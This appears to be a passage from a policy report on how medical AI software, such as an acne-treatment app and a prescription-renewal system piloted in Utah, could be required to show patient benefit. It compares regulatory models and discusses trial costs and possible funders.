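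The reviews don't show whether patients' skin improves, whether they stop treatment because of irritation, or whether they do as well as they would with a doctor. This is less worrying for acne than for sepsis, since trials have already shown that the standard acne treatments work. A trial could also easily check whether the app's patients benefit, by randomising people to the app or to an online visit with a doctor. Acne drug trials usually run for 12 weeks. If about 40 percent did well either way, roughly 750 patients would be enough to rule out the app being worse by 10 percentage points or more.

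Utah's earlier pilot suggests that evidence of benefit would come late, if at all. Since January 2026, a system from another company, Doctronic, has renewed existing prescriptions there. Early data the state presented to its Medical Board showed that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another, which is a better benchmark than a raw agreement rate. The state also removed one drug from the list and began an independent evaluation. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began with safety measures and left public health outcomes for later, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update.

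The Medical Board wanted the state to suspend the renewal pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. They kept the power to change or cancel the pilot, which is simpler than the FDA's power over a cleared device.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the acne app is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. The exclusion for decision-support software does not seem to cover the app, because it analyses images and patients use it directly.

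### Cost, delay and enforcement

Each of these models avoids some of the usual objections to requiring more evidence and runs into others:

| Model | Cost, especially for small companies | Delay before patients get the software | If the evidence is missing or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three phases | High, at 2,500 patients per device | Some, if the 500-patient study comes before clearance | Insurers could refuse to pay, but there is no deadline or rule for withdrawal |
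| Paragon's surveillance | Low | None | The registry alerts the FDA, but nobody has to take part |
| IMDRF draft | Moderate, mostly for monitoring | Little, since release begins at a few sites | Depends on each country's law |
| AI Airlock workshop | Moderate, for independent testing | Depends on which updates need a new review | The participants wanted some enforceable rules but did not write any |
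| Utah's pilot | Low, mostly for physicians' time | Little, since sales begin under supervision | The permission ends after a year unless the state extends it |

An algorithm is cheapest and fastest to bring to market if its developer never tests whether patients benefit. Drug companies have often been late with confirmatory trials even though the FDA could withdraw the approval, so requiring trials of algorithms would probably achieve very little without a penalty.

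Abulibdeh and colleagues explain why companies won't run the trials on their own initiative. Investors value a young company by whether it has FDA clearance, and insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. A trial costs money and might show that the product doesn't work. If each patient cost $2,000 to recruit and follow, a 2,000-patient trial would cost $4 million, which a large manufacturer could afford but a start-up might not.

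Companies with similar products could share the cost of a trial. With 1,000 patients in each arm, five separate two-arm trials would need 10,000 patients, while one trial comparing all five products with the same control group would need 6,000. Trials that randomise alerts and take results from hospital records would also cost much less per patient.

Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that the National Institutes of Health and FDA research grants should fund the studies around clearance. They do not name a funder for the larger outcome trials, but they want insurers to pay only for devices with a demonstrated benefit. Medicare already covers some treatments only for patients who take part in a study, and it could do the same for software that it pays for separately. This would not work for much hospital software, such as sepsis alarms, because Medicare generally pays a fixed amount for a hospital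 stay, whatever algorithms the hospital uses, and so has no separate payment to withhold.

For that kind of software, hospitals are the most plausible funders. They pay for the product, hold the records, and lose money and staff time if it doesn't work. A group of 20 hospitals about to install an alarm can turn it on in random order over a year and compare deaths in hospitals that have it with deaths in those still waiting. This adds little to the cost of installation and doesn't require the FDA to do anything. But a hospital group doesn't have to publish the result, and 20 hospitals would still be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the sepsis example.
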